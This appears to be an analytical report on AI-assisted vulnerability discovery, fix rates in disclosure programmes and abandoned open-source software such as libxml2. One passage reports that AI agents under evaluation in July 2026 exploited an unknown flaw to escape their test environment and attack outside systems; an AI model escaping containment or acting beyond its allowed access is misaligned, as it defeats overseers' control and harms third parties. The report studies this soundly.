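The older studies describe people working by hand or with simpler tools. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used mathematical models to study the effects of better tools. They found that better methods of discovery could help attackers more than defenders. According to CSET's one-page summary, if both attack programs and patches took no time to write, 30% more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than without that technology. Attackers can use a new attack program at once, but a patch does nothing until the owner installs it. Getting owners to install patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed flaws by about a quarter. Abandoned programs get no new patches, so only attackers would benefit from the faster tools.

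Searching has since become easy enough for amateurs. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes spending six hours with two free AI models to find a flaw in a plugin, or add-on, for the website software WordPress. More than 40,000 websites use the plugin, and an outside security company confirmed the flaw within a day of receiving the report. Otto deliberately avoided abandoned software with few users, reasoning that nobody would care about a bug there or be safer for its discovery. An attacker would also have little interest in software with few users, but would not avoid abandoned software. A plugin with 40,000 users and no author is a better target than a maintained one because its flaws stay open.

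Experts can get much more from ordinary models. On the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, Provos describes finding the 1998 OpenBSD mistake again with models available to any customer, at a cost of $30 to $150 per project searched. This is weak evidence about independent rediscovery, because Provos had written the code, knew that it contained a flaw and guided part of the search. Provos's system also found previously unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects, which is stronger evidence. In one of them, GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, found an eighteen-year-old flaw.

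Restricting the best models gives defenders limited time. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. On a test built from browser flaws, GLM 5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. On a wider set of security tests, open-weight models are about eight months behind closed ones. If only a restricted model can find a flaw in abandoned software today, an open-weight model will probably be able to find it while machines are still running that software.

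It is less clear whether easier searching leads different people to the same flaws. Ozment's first explanation for rediscovery was that finders use similar tools, and AI may have made tools more alike than ever. Some recent cases fit this explanation. A comment on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quotes OpenAI as saying that its tool had independently identified faulty code matching four of the six flaws fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a small networking program common in home routers. That is more than five times the rate in *Taking Stock*, but it concerns a single program, and OpenAI chose the example. Lbath and colleagues also mention a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, that three parties reported within six weeks.

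Far more people are also looking for flaws. In the first ten months of 2026, CVE records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never had one before. These people reported what they found. Presumably some other newcomers did not, but no public record covers them, so the evidence that AI has raised p is still indirect.

### How many published flaws attackers use

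Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, people had used AI to find 1,061 of the recorded flaws, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published flaws attributed to Project Glasswing.

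These figures favor publishing, but they are closer to estimates of q than of p because they measure how often attackers use a flaw that everyone can read about. The invented q of 0.6 was far too high for a typical flaw. A low q limits the damage that publishing an average flaw can do, but the threshold test depends on the ratio of p to q. If q is 1.3% and p is 0.2%, owners still have to patch 85% of machines before publishing helps.

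Even a small share of exploited flaws can do a great deal of harm. Of the 89,749 flaws recorded from January to October, 1.3% is nearly 1,200, and if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. VulnCheck, however, counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within a month of publication, and said such early attacks had not kept pace with the growth in records. But that count gives equal weight to a flaw that affects a dozen machines and one that affects the 40,000 websites running Otto's plugin. Attackers choose flaws that reach many victims or valuable ones, so the few they use are likely to matter much more than the rest.

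Attackers also often target the kinds of products that go unmaintained. Of the nearly 500 exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in those six months, 163 were in content management systems (website software such as WordPress) and 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls. An average across all software therefore probably understates the risk for an abandoned website add-on or an old router.

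Some attacks are also missing from the figures because they haven't happened yet. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in VulnCheck's list was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, so many flaws published in the autumn had not had time to reach it. A maintained product usually has a patch by then, but an abandoned one remains just as vulnerable however long the attack takes to come. Attacks are also counted only if somebody notices and reports them. A company's security staff may well do so, but a family with an old router almost certainly won't.

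#### Attacks that used AI-found flaws

VulnCheck's 14 cases are confirmed attacks on flaws that AI had helped to find, but they don't show that attackers used AI to find any of those flaws. The published summary doesn't state whether the attacks began before or after the flaws were published. If they began afterwards, defenders found the flaws and attackers read about them, which is the harm that opponents of publication worry about. Lbath and colleagues found confirmed incidents in which attackers had used AI agents, but no source that could attribute a measurable share of break-ins to such agents.

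The clearest case of an AI finding a flaw and attacking with it came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment. They then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and the evaluation organisation METR independently confirmed this. The incident shows that current AI can find and exploit flaws in real targets without a published description, but not how often attackers will use it to do so.

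Flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication give a better clue to p. They made up 28.9% of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found a similar share, 24% to 30%, in CISA's separate list for the years since 2022. Taken at face value, these figures put p at about a quarter of q, which means publishing helps once about three quarters of owners patch. But p would be higher if attackers might have found some of the other flaws later by themselves. It may be much lower for flaws that defenders find by searching, because many of the flaws counted here became public only when somebody caught attackers using them.

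If attackers had begun finding many flaws with AI, the share of flaws they exploit before publication would probably be rising, and so far it isn't. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks have not sped up. Defenders may be keeping up with the larger number of flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that show up in the lists. If the second explanation is right, the current pace of attacks is a poor guide to the next few years, which is the period that matters for equipment that nobody will ever patch.

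### What would settle the question

The most direct measurement would be to have two teams search the same abandoned program independently and compare their results. If the teams find m and n flaws and have k in common, the program contains roughly m × n / k in total. For example, if each team finds 100 flaws, an overlap of 10 implies a total of about 1,000, and an overlap of 80 implies 125. Teams using similar models will overlap more than chance predicts, which makes this estimate too low. But the overlap is more useful than the total for the threshold test, since attackers will also be using similar models. The Arizona State results could have provided such a comparison, but WeLiveSecurity's account of them gives only the team's totals beside Mythos's 479, not how many flaws were on both lists.

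AI companies could also repeat RAND's study with newer data. Anthropic has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report, and it could record the share that other people report or attackers use each month before it reports them. It could publish that percentage without revealing any flaw. Results broken down by type of software would be especially helpful, because the rate for browsers is a poor guide to the rate for pump controllers.

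Lists of exploited flaws would be more informative if each entry gave the dates of the first known attack and of publication, the tool that found the flaw, and whether a patch existed. The CVE Program already tags flaws in products that were unsupported when it assigned the CVE number. With these dates and tags, researchers could compare attacks on tagged and untagged flaws before and after publication, and see whether publishing a flaw that nobody will fix leads to more attacks. The comparison would still miss attacks that owners never notice. Decoy machines that run abandoned products and log every break-in would catch some of these, and could show which flaws attackers were using before publication.

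## How many AI-found flaws have been fixed

Publishing a flaw helps only if enough owners can patch it, and they can't until somebody writes a fix. Companies that use AI to search other people's software for flaws now publish how many of the flaws they report have been fixed. Anthropic's programme, the largest, had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November 2026 and recorded fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. Maintainers have fixed a larger share of the flaws reported by smaller programmes that checked their findings more thoroughly, and in two cases more than half.

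In each programme, a model reads a project's code and proposes candidates, or suspected flaws, often with a test that makes the program misbehave. People or automatic tests filter the candidates, and the maintainer gets a report on the rest. Programmes differ mainly in how thoroughly they check candidates before reporting them and whether they help write the fix.

### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic opened its public dashboard on 22 May 2026, and the figures for that day serve as a baseline for the November ones.

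| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports sent without one | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed at source | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The 37,966 candidates are separate crashes or suspected flaws that Anthropic's Claude models have produced, counted before anyone has examined them. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck divided the number of fixes by the number of candidates and got 0.8%, but that percentage mostly reflects how many candidates nobody has examined yet.

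By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and judged 6,009 valid, which gives the 94.2% "true positive rate" on the dashboard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a true positive as a finding that the firm confirmed is a real bug, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 unreviewed candidates.

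Only 1,862 of the 6,009 valid findings had gone to a maintainer. The other 4,100 or so include bugs that other people had already reported and flaws that Anthropic hasn't had the capacity to report. The dashboard doesn't separate the two groups.

Most of the reports sent to maintainers had no outside check. Some maintainers had asked for raw findings, and Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. Because some of the 5,087 reports are mistaken, the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed is probably somewhat higher than 12%.

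Finding candidate flaws is also still much faster than reporting them. Between the two dates, Anthropic's models added 14,947 candidates, while the number of reports grew by 3,491. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace then. The backlog has since grown by half, although many of the candidates in it will turn out to be false positives or duplicates.

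#### Old and new reports

The 12% mixes reports of very different ages. A report from late October, which its maintainer had had only days to act on, counts as much as one from April. Tracking only the reports from one period would be fairer. Anthropic doesn't publish such a figure, but we can estimate its range from the dashboard. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the first 1,596 flaws (6%) by 22 May. If every later fix had also been for one of those flaws, the total by November would be 629, or 39%. Many of the later fixes must have been for newer reports, so the true share after more than five months is between 6% and 39%. Even 39% is low for reports that were all well past Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates, and if many of them dated from before May, the limits would be higher.

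Anthropic's total number of reports fell between October and November because it stopped counting the many that duplicated its own other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. This also complicates the comparison with May. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates. If all of them had been in the total, keeping them would have put the November fix rate at about 9%, so some of the apparent improvement since May may come from the change in counting. Maintainers had already received the duplicates, and someone had to identify them.

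The count is also too low for other reasons. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by having Claude scan the project's code. The dashboard also counts only patches made after Anthropic reports the flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) includes in its September count 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic contacted them. In an abandoned project, by contrast, a flaw waiting to be reported will still be there when the report goes out.

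Maintainers evidently fix the worst flaws first. By May they had fixed 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, about 14%, but only 22 of the other 1,066 reported flaws, or 2%. If the ratings are right, the overall rate therefore understates how much of the danger the programme has removed. Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could include only flaws that already had a patch, which were bound to be the quicker ones to fix.

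#### Reports without a reply

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, which leaves 1,452 without a reply. These unanswered reports are not a reliable measure of abandonment. Some probably went to projects whose authors have left, but others will have reached a volunteer with a backlog of unread reports or an address that nobody checks. A few of the flaws may have been fixed, because the dashboard counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied. The dashboard also doesn't give the number of projects that didn't reply, so the unanswered reports could be concentrated in a few projects or spread across many.

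In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no fix. At least 3,006 of them, about two thirds, were in projects where somebody had replied, so abandonment can explain at most about a third of the unfixed flaws, even if every unanswered report went to an abandoned project. In the software that Anthropic chose to search, most unfixed flaws were therefore reported to maintainers who have read the report and have either not finished the fix or decided against it.

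### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes for the same day in November, with 217, only 15 more than in September. Garrity, who wrote it, calls the result a "staggering failure". The trade press repeated the figure, for instance in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

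The figure of 217 also comes from Anthropic, but from its ledger, which lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry contains little more than a date and a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw only after the disclosure period ends.

This delay probably accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so a flaw that a maintainer fixed in October could still appear in the November ledger as merely reported. Anthropic's list of CVEs has the same lag. Maintainers and others had issued 230 CVE numbers for its findings, but fewer than a hundred were on the public list, because the rest belonged to findings still inside the disclosure period or to records not yet published.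 From September to November, the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the ledger gained 15.

VulnCheck's research also suggests that the ledger's count of 217 fixes is too low. Garrity searches public records for flaws credited to Anthropic and had found 442 CVEs by 9 November, about twice that count. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, but most maintainers publish the two together.

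The ledger and the dashboard nearly agree on the number of reports. The ledger has 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and the dashboard counts 5,087 reports. The difference of 189 is about the size of the group that was waiting to be sent in September. But Garrity also found mismatches that a delay can't explain, such as 70 CVEs in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another on the same day, so some of the gap in fixes may be due to error.

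#### Whether 94.2% is believable

VulnCheck's Garrity separately asks how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while the ledger was filling up with duplicates and withdrawals. The definition of the rate explains most of this, because a duplicate of a real bug is still a real bug, so marking it as a duplicate doesn't lower the rate. Anthropic also withdraws findings for reasons other than error, for example when an edit to the details produces a new entry.

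A harder objection is that the rate measures something maintainers care about less than Anthropic does. A firm can confirm that a strange file crashes a program, and the maintainer can reasonably answer that nobody would be attacked that way. Severity ratings differ too. Among the flaws for which Garrity had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity bands, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. In Anthropic's own comparison, outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, but that comparison covers only findings that had made it into the ledger, and Anthropic hired the firms. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have some reason to rate a flaw low, since a low rating means less urgent work.

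Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade press article *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found that part of it holds and part rests on a misreading. Cornelißen adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source half of the programme. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products with Anthropic's model and patches quietly don't appear in any public record. Those repairs may well outnumber the public ones. In three weeks in May, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the dashboard listed as fixed by open-source maintainers by November.

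### Programmes that do more of the work

The fix rate was much higher in the pilot codenamed MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model made the first scan and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone wrote to the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws.

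The 55 fixes are in the projects' own code, but only 14 of them had gone into a finished version that users could install. It isn't clear which number to compare with Anthropic's 12%, because the dashboard describes its count as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", while the glossary requires only that a patch has landed. If Anthropic counts only released fixes, the two programmes' rates are almost equal, at 14% for MDASH and 12% for Anthropic. If it counts changes to the code, MDASH's rate is more than four times as high, even though its reports are newer.

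Microsoft has also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports that led to 38 accepted fixes (64%) and 33 CVEs. Few projects have as many active developers as the kernel, so this is close to the best result anyone could expect from careful reports.

Patch the Planet, the programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, has sent many more reports than MDASH. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, an undated running tally, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%) and were considering fixes for another 213. The remaining 1,357 had no proposed fix. The total includes reports closed after a first look, so the share of real bugs with a fix is higher. In the programme's first week, maintainers accepted 37 of 64 proposed changes, a higher rate partly because a change already written is much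 easier to accept than a bug report. The programme had also grown from 19 projects to 70, and its engineers can't write every patch.

Maintainers in the programme seem to value the reports. In *From the maintainers*, a set of comments collected by Trail of Bits, one maintainer rated them above every other report the project had received that year. The search had found nine new flaws in four days. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they are unlikely to include any from people who disliked the experience.

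These results suggest that checking and help with patches raise the fix rate, but the comparison is rough because the programmes worked on different projects, sent their reports at different times and counted different things. MDASH also sent each project about 16 reports on average, few enough for a small team to get through. At ImageMagick, which makes widely used image-conversion software, a maintainer takes between half an hour and an hour to read and understand a security report, before any work on the fix. At that rate, 16 reports would take a working day or two, and 100 would take one or two weeks.

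### Reports without a human check

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service, OSS Scanner, therefore skips the review. Projects that sign up get free, repeated scans by Anthropic's strongest models and receive the findings directly. VulnCheck objects that this moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, which is true, although these maintainers chose to sign up.

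The best account of how this works in practice comes from curl, the data-transfer tool whose maintainers had suspended their reporting channels for a month in the summer. Earlier in the year, curl had received five reports from Anthropic's Mythos. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one as a flaw, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Garrity cites this one-in-five rate because it is far below 94.2%, but five reports are too few to infer much about thousands.

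*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a larger sample. On 5 November, within days of joining, the project received one email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Claude had rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low. After several days of hard work, the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs that didn't affect security, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it described.

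Both sides can find support in these figures. Only 11% of the reports described a vulnerability by curl's standard, but 91% described a real defect. The second number is close to Anthropic's true positive rate, even though no outside firm had checked the reports. Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The maintainers had also recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the count might have been somewhat higher a year ago. Curl is also among the most closely searched programs in the world, so there may not have been much left to find.

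By 18 November, thirteen days after the email, curl's maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. That is a far higher rate than on Anthropic's dashboard, though these reports were much less important. Some of the supplied patches were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix by hand. Hardly any of the bugs had ever affected a user, and Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

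#### Fixing minor flaws in public

curl handled these 45 reports in public. On 20 October it had adopted a policy of dealing with minor vulnerabilities in the open, and Stenberg posted each report as a separate item on the project's public page, spread over several days to spare the team. Anyone could then comment on how serious a report was, propose a fix or review somebody else's. Under coordinated disclosure a few trusted people would have had to do all of this in secret.

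Reporting flaws publicly lets attackers read about them before a fix exists. curl's maintainers judge that for flaws this small, the extra help matters more than secrecy, and 40 of the 45 turned out not to be vulnerabilities, so secrecy would have protected little. This judgement depends on having a maintainer who can pick out the serious reports first and keep them private.

### What the rates leave out

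Every programme described here selects projects in a way that leaves out most abandoned software. Anthropic began with more than a thousand projects that much of the internet depends on. All six projects in the MDASH pilot were already receiving money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and people download their software more than 20 billion times a month. Maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet, and a project's core maintainers have to sign it up for OSS Scanner. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and Anthropic looks at how often a project publishes updates. The service also usually excludes forks, which are copies of a project that other people develop separately, though a fork is one way for an abandoned program to find a new maintainer.

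These rules make sense, because a report does more good where somebody will act on it, but they mean that the fix rates come from some of the best-maintained open-source software. Of the 95 CVEs that Anthropic had listed publicly by November, 37 were in wolfSSL, LibreOffice (an office suite) and FreeRDP (a tool for controlling another computer over a network), all of which have active developers. If maintainers like these have fixed 12% of the reports so far, the rate is likely to be lower for small programs with one part-time author, and it will be close to zero for programs whose author has left.

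Some of the thousand projects Anthropic selected may have stopped getting updates without any announcement, since even important programs can be neglected. Reports sent to those projects would be among the 1,452 that got no reply. Anthropic can identify the neglected ones better than almost anyone, because it has written to 680 projects in the past year and knows which answered.

The most useful addition to Anthropic's dashboard would be a table of reports grouped by the month they were sent, with the shares that maintainers had acknowledged, fixed, and released a fix for after 30, 90 and 180 days. Readers could then tell whether flaws remain unfixed because repairs are slow or because the reports are recent. A second breakdown, by the date of each project's last release before the report, would show how the fix rate falls as projects become less active. If projects that had published nothing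 for two years fixed 1% of their flaws while active ones fixed 40%, a single rate of 12% would be a very poor estimate for either group. Anthropic could publish both breakdowns without naming a project or describing a flaw.

Anthropic could also record why each flaw remains open. Its disclosure rules already require it to contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, so it must know how often it does so and how often the coordinator also fails to find anyone. It could separately count the flaws whose maintainers declined a fix, those with a fix written but not yet released, and those it published because the deadline passed without a patch. The last count matters most for unmaintained software.

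Better reporting on the chosen projects would still leave out the rest. To cover those, a programme would have to draw a random sample from all installed software, including old and obscure packages, and try to reach a maintainer for each package in the sample. It could do most of this without searching for flaws. Asking a few hundred projects who handles their security reports would give a first estimate of how many have someone to receive them.

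## How much software in use has nobody to fix it

Researchers have mostly looked for signs of abandonment in public records, because asking each project who handles its security reports would be slow. Most of their work covers packages, which are pieces of code that programmers download from a public registry and build into their own software. Much of it concerns npm, the JavaScript registry, which held more than a million packages in 2020.

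### What counts as abandoned

The simplest test of whether software is maintained is how long ago somebody last changed the code or released a version. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counts a package as abandoned if its owner has released nothing for twelve months. By that rule, about 496,000 of the 801,000 packages then on npm, or 62%, were abandoned. That figure is probably too high, according to the paper, because many npm packages are a few lines long and may need no more updates.

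The same test can also make a project look healthier than it is, because a team may add features every week and never open its security reports. When curl closed its reporting channels for a month in the summer of 2026, it would still have counted as active under any rule based on recent changes.

A statement from the owner is better evidence that a project is unmaintained. Since 2017 GitHub has let owners "archive" a project, which freezes it and puts a banner on its page, and some owners say in the project's introduction that they no longer maintain it. Few of these notices are wrong, but they depend on the owner posting one. In *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, a catalogue of how projects end, the programmer Nesbitt describes the most common case as a "ghost maintainer", who moved on years ago without archiving anything and left messages unanswered.

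End-of-life dates work well for commercial products and for large projects that publish a schedule, as PHP does for its old versions. Small projects seldom have one, because open-source support often fades gradually for personal reasons and nobody announces the end. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) held a conference talk on this problem in October. An end-of-life date can also mislead, because a Linux distributor may keep patching a version after the original project has dropped it.

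### Counts of abandoned packages

In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues tried to count only clear cases of abandonment. They looked at npm packages that people had downloaded at least 10,000 times in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its owner had said so, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. Of 28,100 packages, 4,108 (15%) met one of these conditions during the six years. The abandoned packages had been about as popular as the rest, so heavy use doesn't seem to protect a package from abandonment.

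The researchers meant 15% as a lower bound. They could detect a two-year silence only if it began in the middle two years of the period. They also left out 7,124 packages that had shown little activity in any year, because they couldn't tell which were finished and which were abandoned. If all of these were abandoned, the share would be about 32%.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Weekend at Bernie's*, looked instead for evidence that somebody would respond. He examined a year of activity in 5,874 repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code and discussions. These repositories held 8,606 of the most heavily used packages from sixteen package managers, the tools that install such code.

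| Status | What happened in the past year | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Active | People changed the code regularly or released a version | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with permission to change the code closed a report, accepted a change or made one | 20.2% |
| Dead | The owner had archived the project, or people wrote in and nobody with permission did anything | 12.1% |
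| Unknown | No activity, and nobody wrote in | 18.9% |

On these figures, between 12% and 31% of the most important open-source projects have nobody to fix a flaw, depending on how many of the unknown projects have an owner who would answer. The share of dead projects was 8% in Python's main registry, 11% in npm and 20% for the Go language. Nesbitt suspects that Go's figure includes some projects that moved to a new address and left the old copy available.

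His test can also misclassify projects. An owner who ignores public complaints may still answer a private email about a serious flaw, and the owner of an "active" project may ignore one. But the test avoids the worst fault of the inactivity rule, because it counts a finished library that nobody has written to as unknown instead of dead. Only 322 of the 713 dead projects had an archive notice, so a search for notices alone would have missed more than half of them.

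The most widely used unmaintained packages are nearly all tiny npm utilities, and three to five million repositories depend on each one. A package of forty lines has little room for mistakes. People also had little reason to look for any, and that lack of interest protected these packages until AI made searching easy.

Across all the projects he studied, Nesbitt also found 110 published security advisories that list no fixed version. In some cases, the package had been abandoned long before anyone reported the flaw.

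Even when someone writes a fix, it may never reach users. In 243 of the dead projects, outsiders proposed changes during the year and nobody accepted any. Some of those changes were security fixes. Among packages from dead or dormant projects, 1,414 had only one account that could publish a new version. If the owner of that account has lost the password or forgotten the package, a finished patch stays unreleased.

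#### Commercial software

Companies build their own products from the same packages. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025. Each codebase is the source code of one customer's software, and 93% of them contained components with no development for at least two years.

The 93% figure depends heavily on how many components a product has, and the average here was 1,180. If only one component in 400 were inactive, and the inactive ones were scattered at random, about 95% of products that size would still contain at least one. So abandoned components could be quite rare despite the 93%. Black Duck doesn't report the share of components that are inactive, which would be more useful.

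Black Duck calls these "zombie components" and describes them as projects where nobody responds to bug reports. But it measured development activity, which also stops when a small library is finished. The company sells audits and tools for tracking components, so it gains when customers worry about them. Many of its audits are done because one company is buying another, so the sample is a poor guide to software in general.

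The audits are more convincing on the related problem of outdated components. Only 7% of the components were the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind. Many of the outdated components come from projects that are still maintained, so these products may be missing fixes that already exist.

### Libraries that nobody chose

A library that a program relies on is called a dependency, and most dependencies are brought in by other dependencies. Suppose a team builds a program with 10 libraries, and each of those uses 10 more. The program then contains 110 libraries, of which the team chose only 10. If each library has a 1% chance of having no maintainer, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 10 chosen libraries is unmaintained, and about a 67% chance that at least one of the 110 is.

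Real libraries often share dependencies, which makes the total smaller, but the chains can also run deeper than two levels. In Black Duck's audits, 64% of components were indirect dependencies. The auditors found 16% of the open-source components only through methods such as matching fragments of code, because these components weren't on any list. Somebody had copied them in by hand or included them without their source.

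An abandoned library in the second layer is harder to deal with than one in the first. A team can replace a library it chose, but to remove one that came with it, the team has to persuade the chosen library's maintainer to drop it, or replace the chosen library as well. Nesbitt describes a further problem, in which the abandoned package has no flaw itself but specifies which versions of another library can be installed with it. If a flaw in that other library is repaired only in a newer version outside the specified range, and nobody updates the range, every program that depends on the abandoned package stays on the flawed version.

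Developers don't often remove abandoned libraries, even ones they chose themselves. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues estimate that the 4,108 abandoned packages directly affected about 78,000 public projects that were still maintained. In a sample of 2,288 such projects, 419 (18%) had removed the abandoned package by September 2023, after 13.5 months on average. Similar projects install ordinary updates at about the same rate (17%) and security patches at a much higher rate (44%). Developers may have judged, often correctly, that a small library with no known flaw could stay.

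Projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package at any given moment if its owner had clearly announced the end of maintenance as if the owner had just gone quiet. Posting such a notice takes an owner a few minutes.

Removing everything unmaintained would also waste effort. *Designing Abandabot* (Miller, He and colleagues) starts from the premise that many abandoned dependencies make little difference to the programs that use them, and reports interviews with 22 open-source maintainers about when one does matter. The earlier *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023) examines why users of the same abandoned package seldom share the work of replacing it. Each would benefit from a guide or a substitute, but each is busy and hopes somebody else will write it.

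### libxml2 and libxslt

Counts like these classify a project as either maintained or unmaintained, but many important libraries have spent years close to the boundary between the two. libxml2 reads XML, a text format for structured data, and libxslt converts XML documents into web pages and other forms. Daniel Veillard wrote libxml2 for GNOME and released it in 2000. Apple, Google and Microsoft later built it into their products.

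Brockmeier (2025) reports in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that by 2017 Nick Wellnhofer was doing much of the work on libxml2 as Veillard's attention moved elsewhere. Wellnhofer funded his work partly with bug-finding rewards from Google, and he stepped down in 2021 because that money was running out. A $10,000 donation from Google brought him back for 2022. By mid-2025 the project had received about $11,000 in all.

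In May 2025 Wellnhofer was again unpaid and spending several hours a week on security reports. On 7 May a researcher at a security company filed three more. One described a way to crash the program, and the researcher asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date but didn't supply a patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about 100 bugs of that kind and didn't consider them security problems. The next day he announced that he would stop keeping libxml2 security reports secret, treat them as ordinary public bugs, and fix them when he had time.

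He also stopped maintaining libxslt, and thought it unlikely that anybody would ever maintain it again. *Security issues in libxslt*, a notice on GNOME's forum, announced that the project badly needed a maintainer and that people had reported two flaws since he left, with publication deadlines of 9 and 13 July 2025. A third report soon followed, with a deadline of 9 August.

libxslt did find a new maintainer, Iván Chavero. According to GNOME's release notes, *libxslt 1.1.45* (2025), a version with security fixes came out on 23 November, more than four months after the first deadline. Apple's engineers had written one of the fixes. Large companies that use an abandoned library can evidently repair it when they want to, but libxslt still needed a maintainer to publish the fixes for everyone else.

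Meanwhile, Wellnhofer was also leaving libxml2. In *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, he called the project "more or less unmaintained for now" and promised to fix only what his latest version had broken, and only until the end of 2025. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* quotes the warning that then appeared on the project's page: "It is foolish to use this software to process untrusted data." Web browsers use the library and routinely process such data.

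The gap between maintainers was short. In *libxml2 video about its abandonment* (Momjian), a discussion among database developers, Chavero wrote that he and Daniel Garcia Moreno had been maintaining the project since 9 December. Posch (2025), in *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained*, welcomed the news but thought such turnover a bad sign. Chavero had been open about needing time to learn the code, and had asked Wellnhofer on the forum about recent changes. A new maintainer can accept patches from the first day but needs much longer to rebuild the old one's knowledge.

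In July 2026, the introduction to GNOME's *libxml2* still described the library as the work of hobbyists and volunteers and advised against using it on untrusted data. According to it, volunteers would look at security reports as best they could, and anyone worried about a flaw was welcome to send a patch. The project also bans AI-generated text in bug reports, patches and comments, so anyone who finds a flaw with AI has to write the report and any patch without it.

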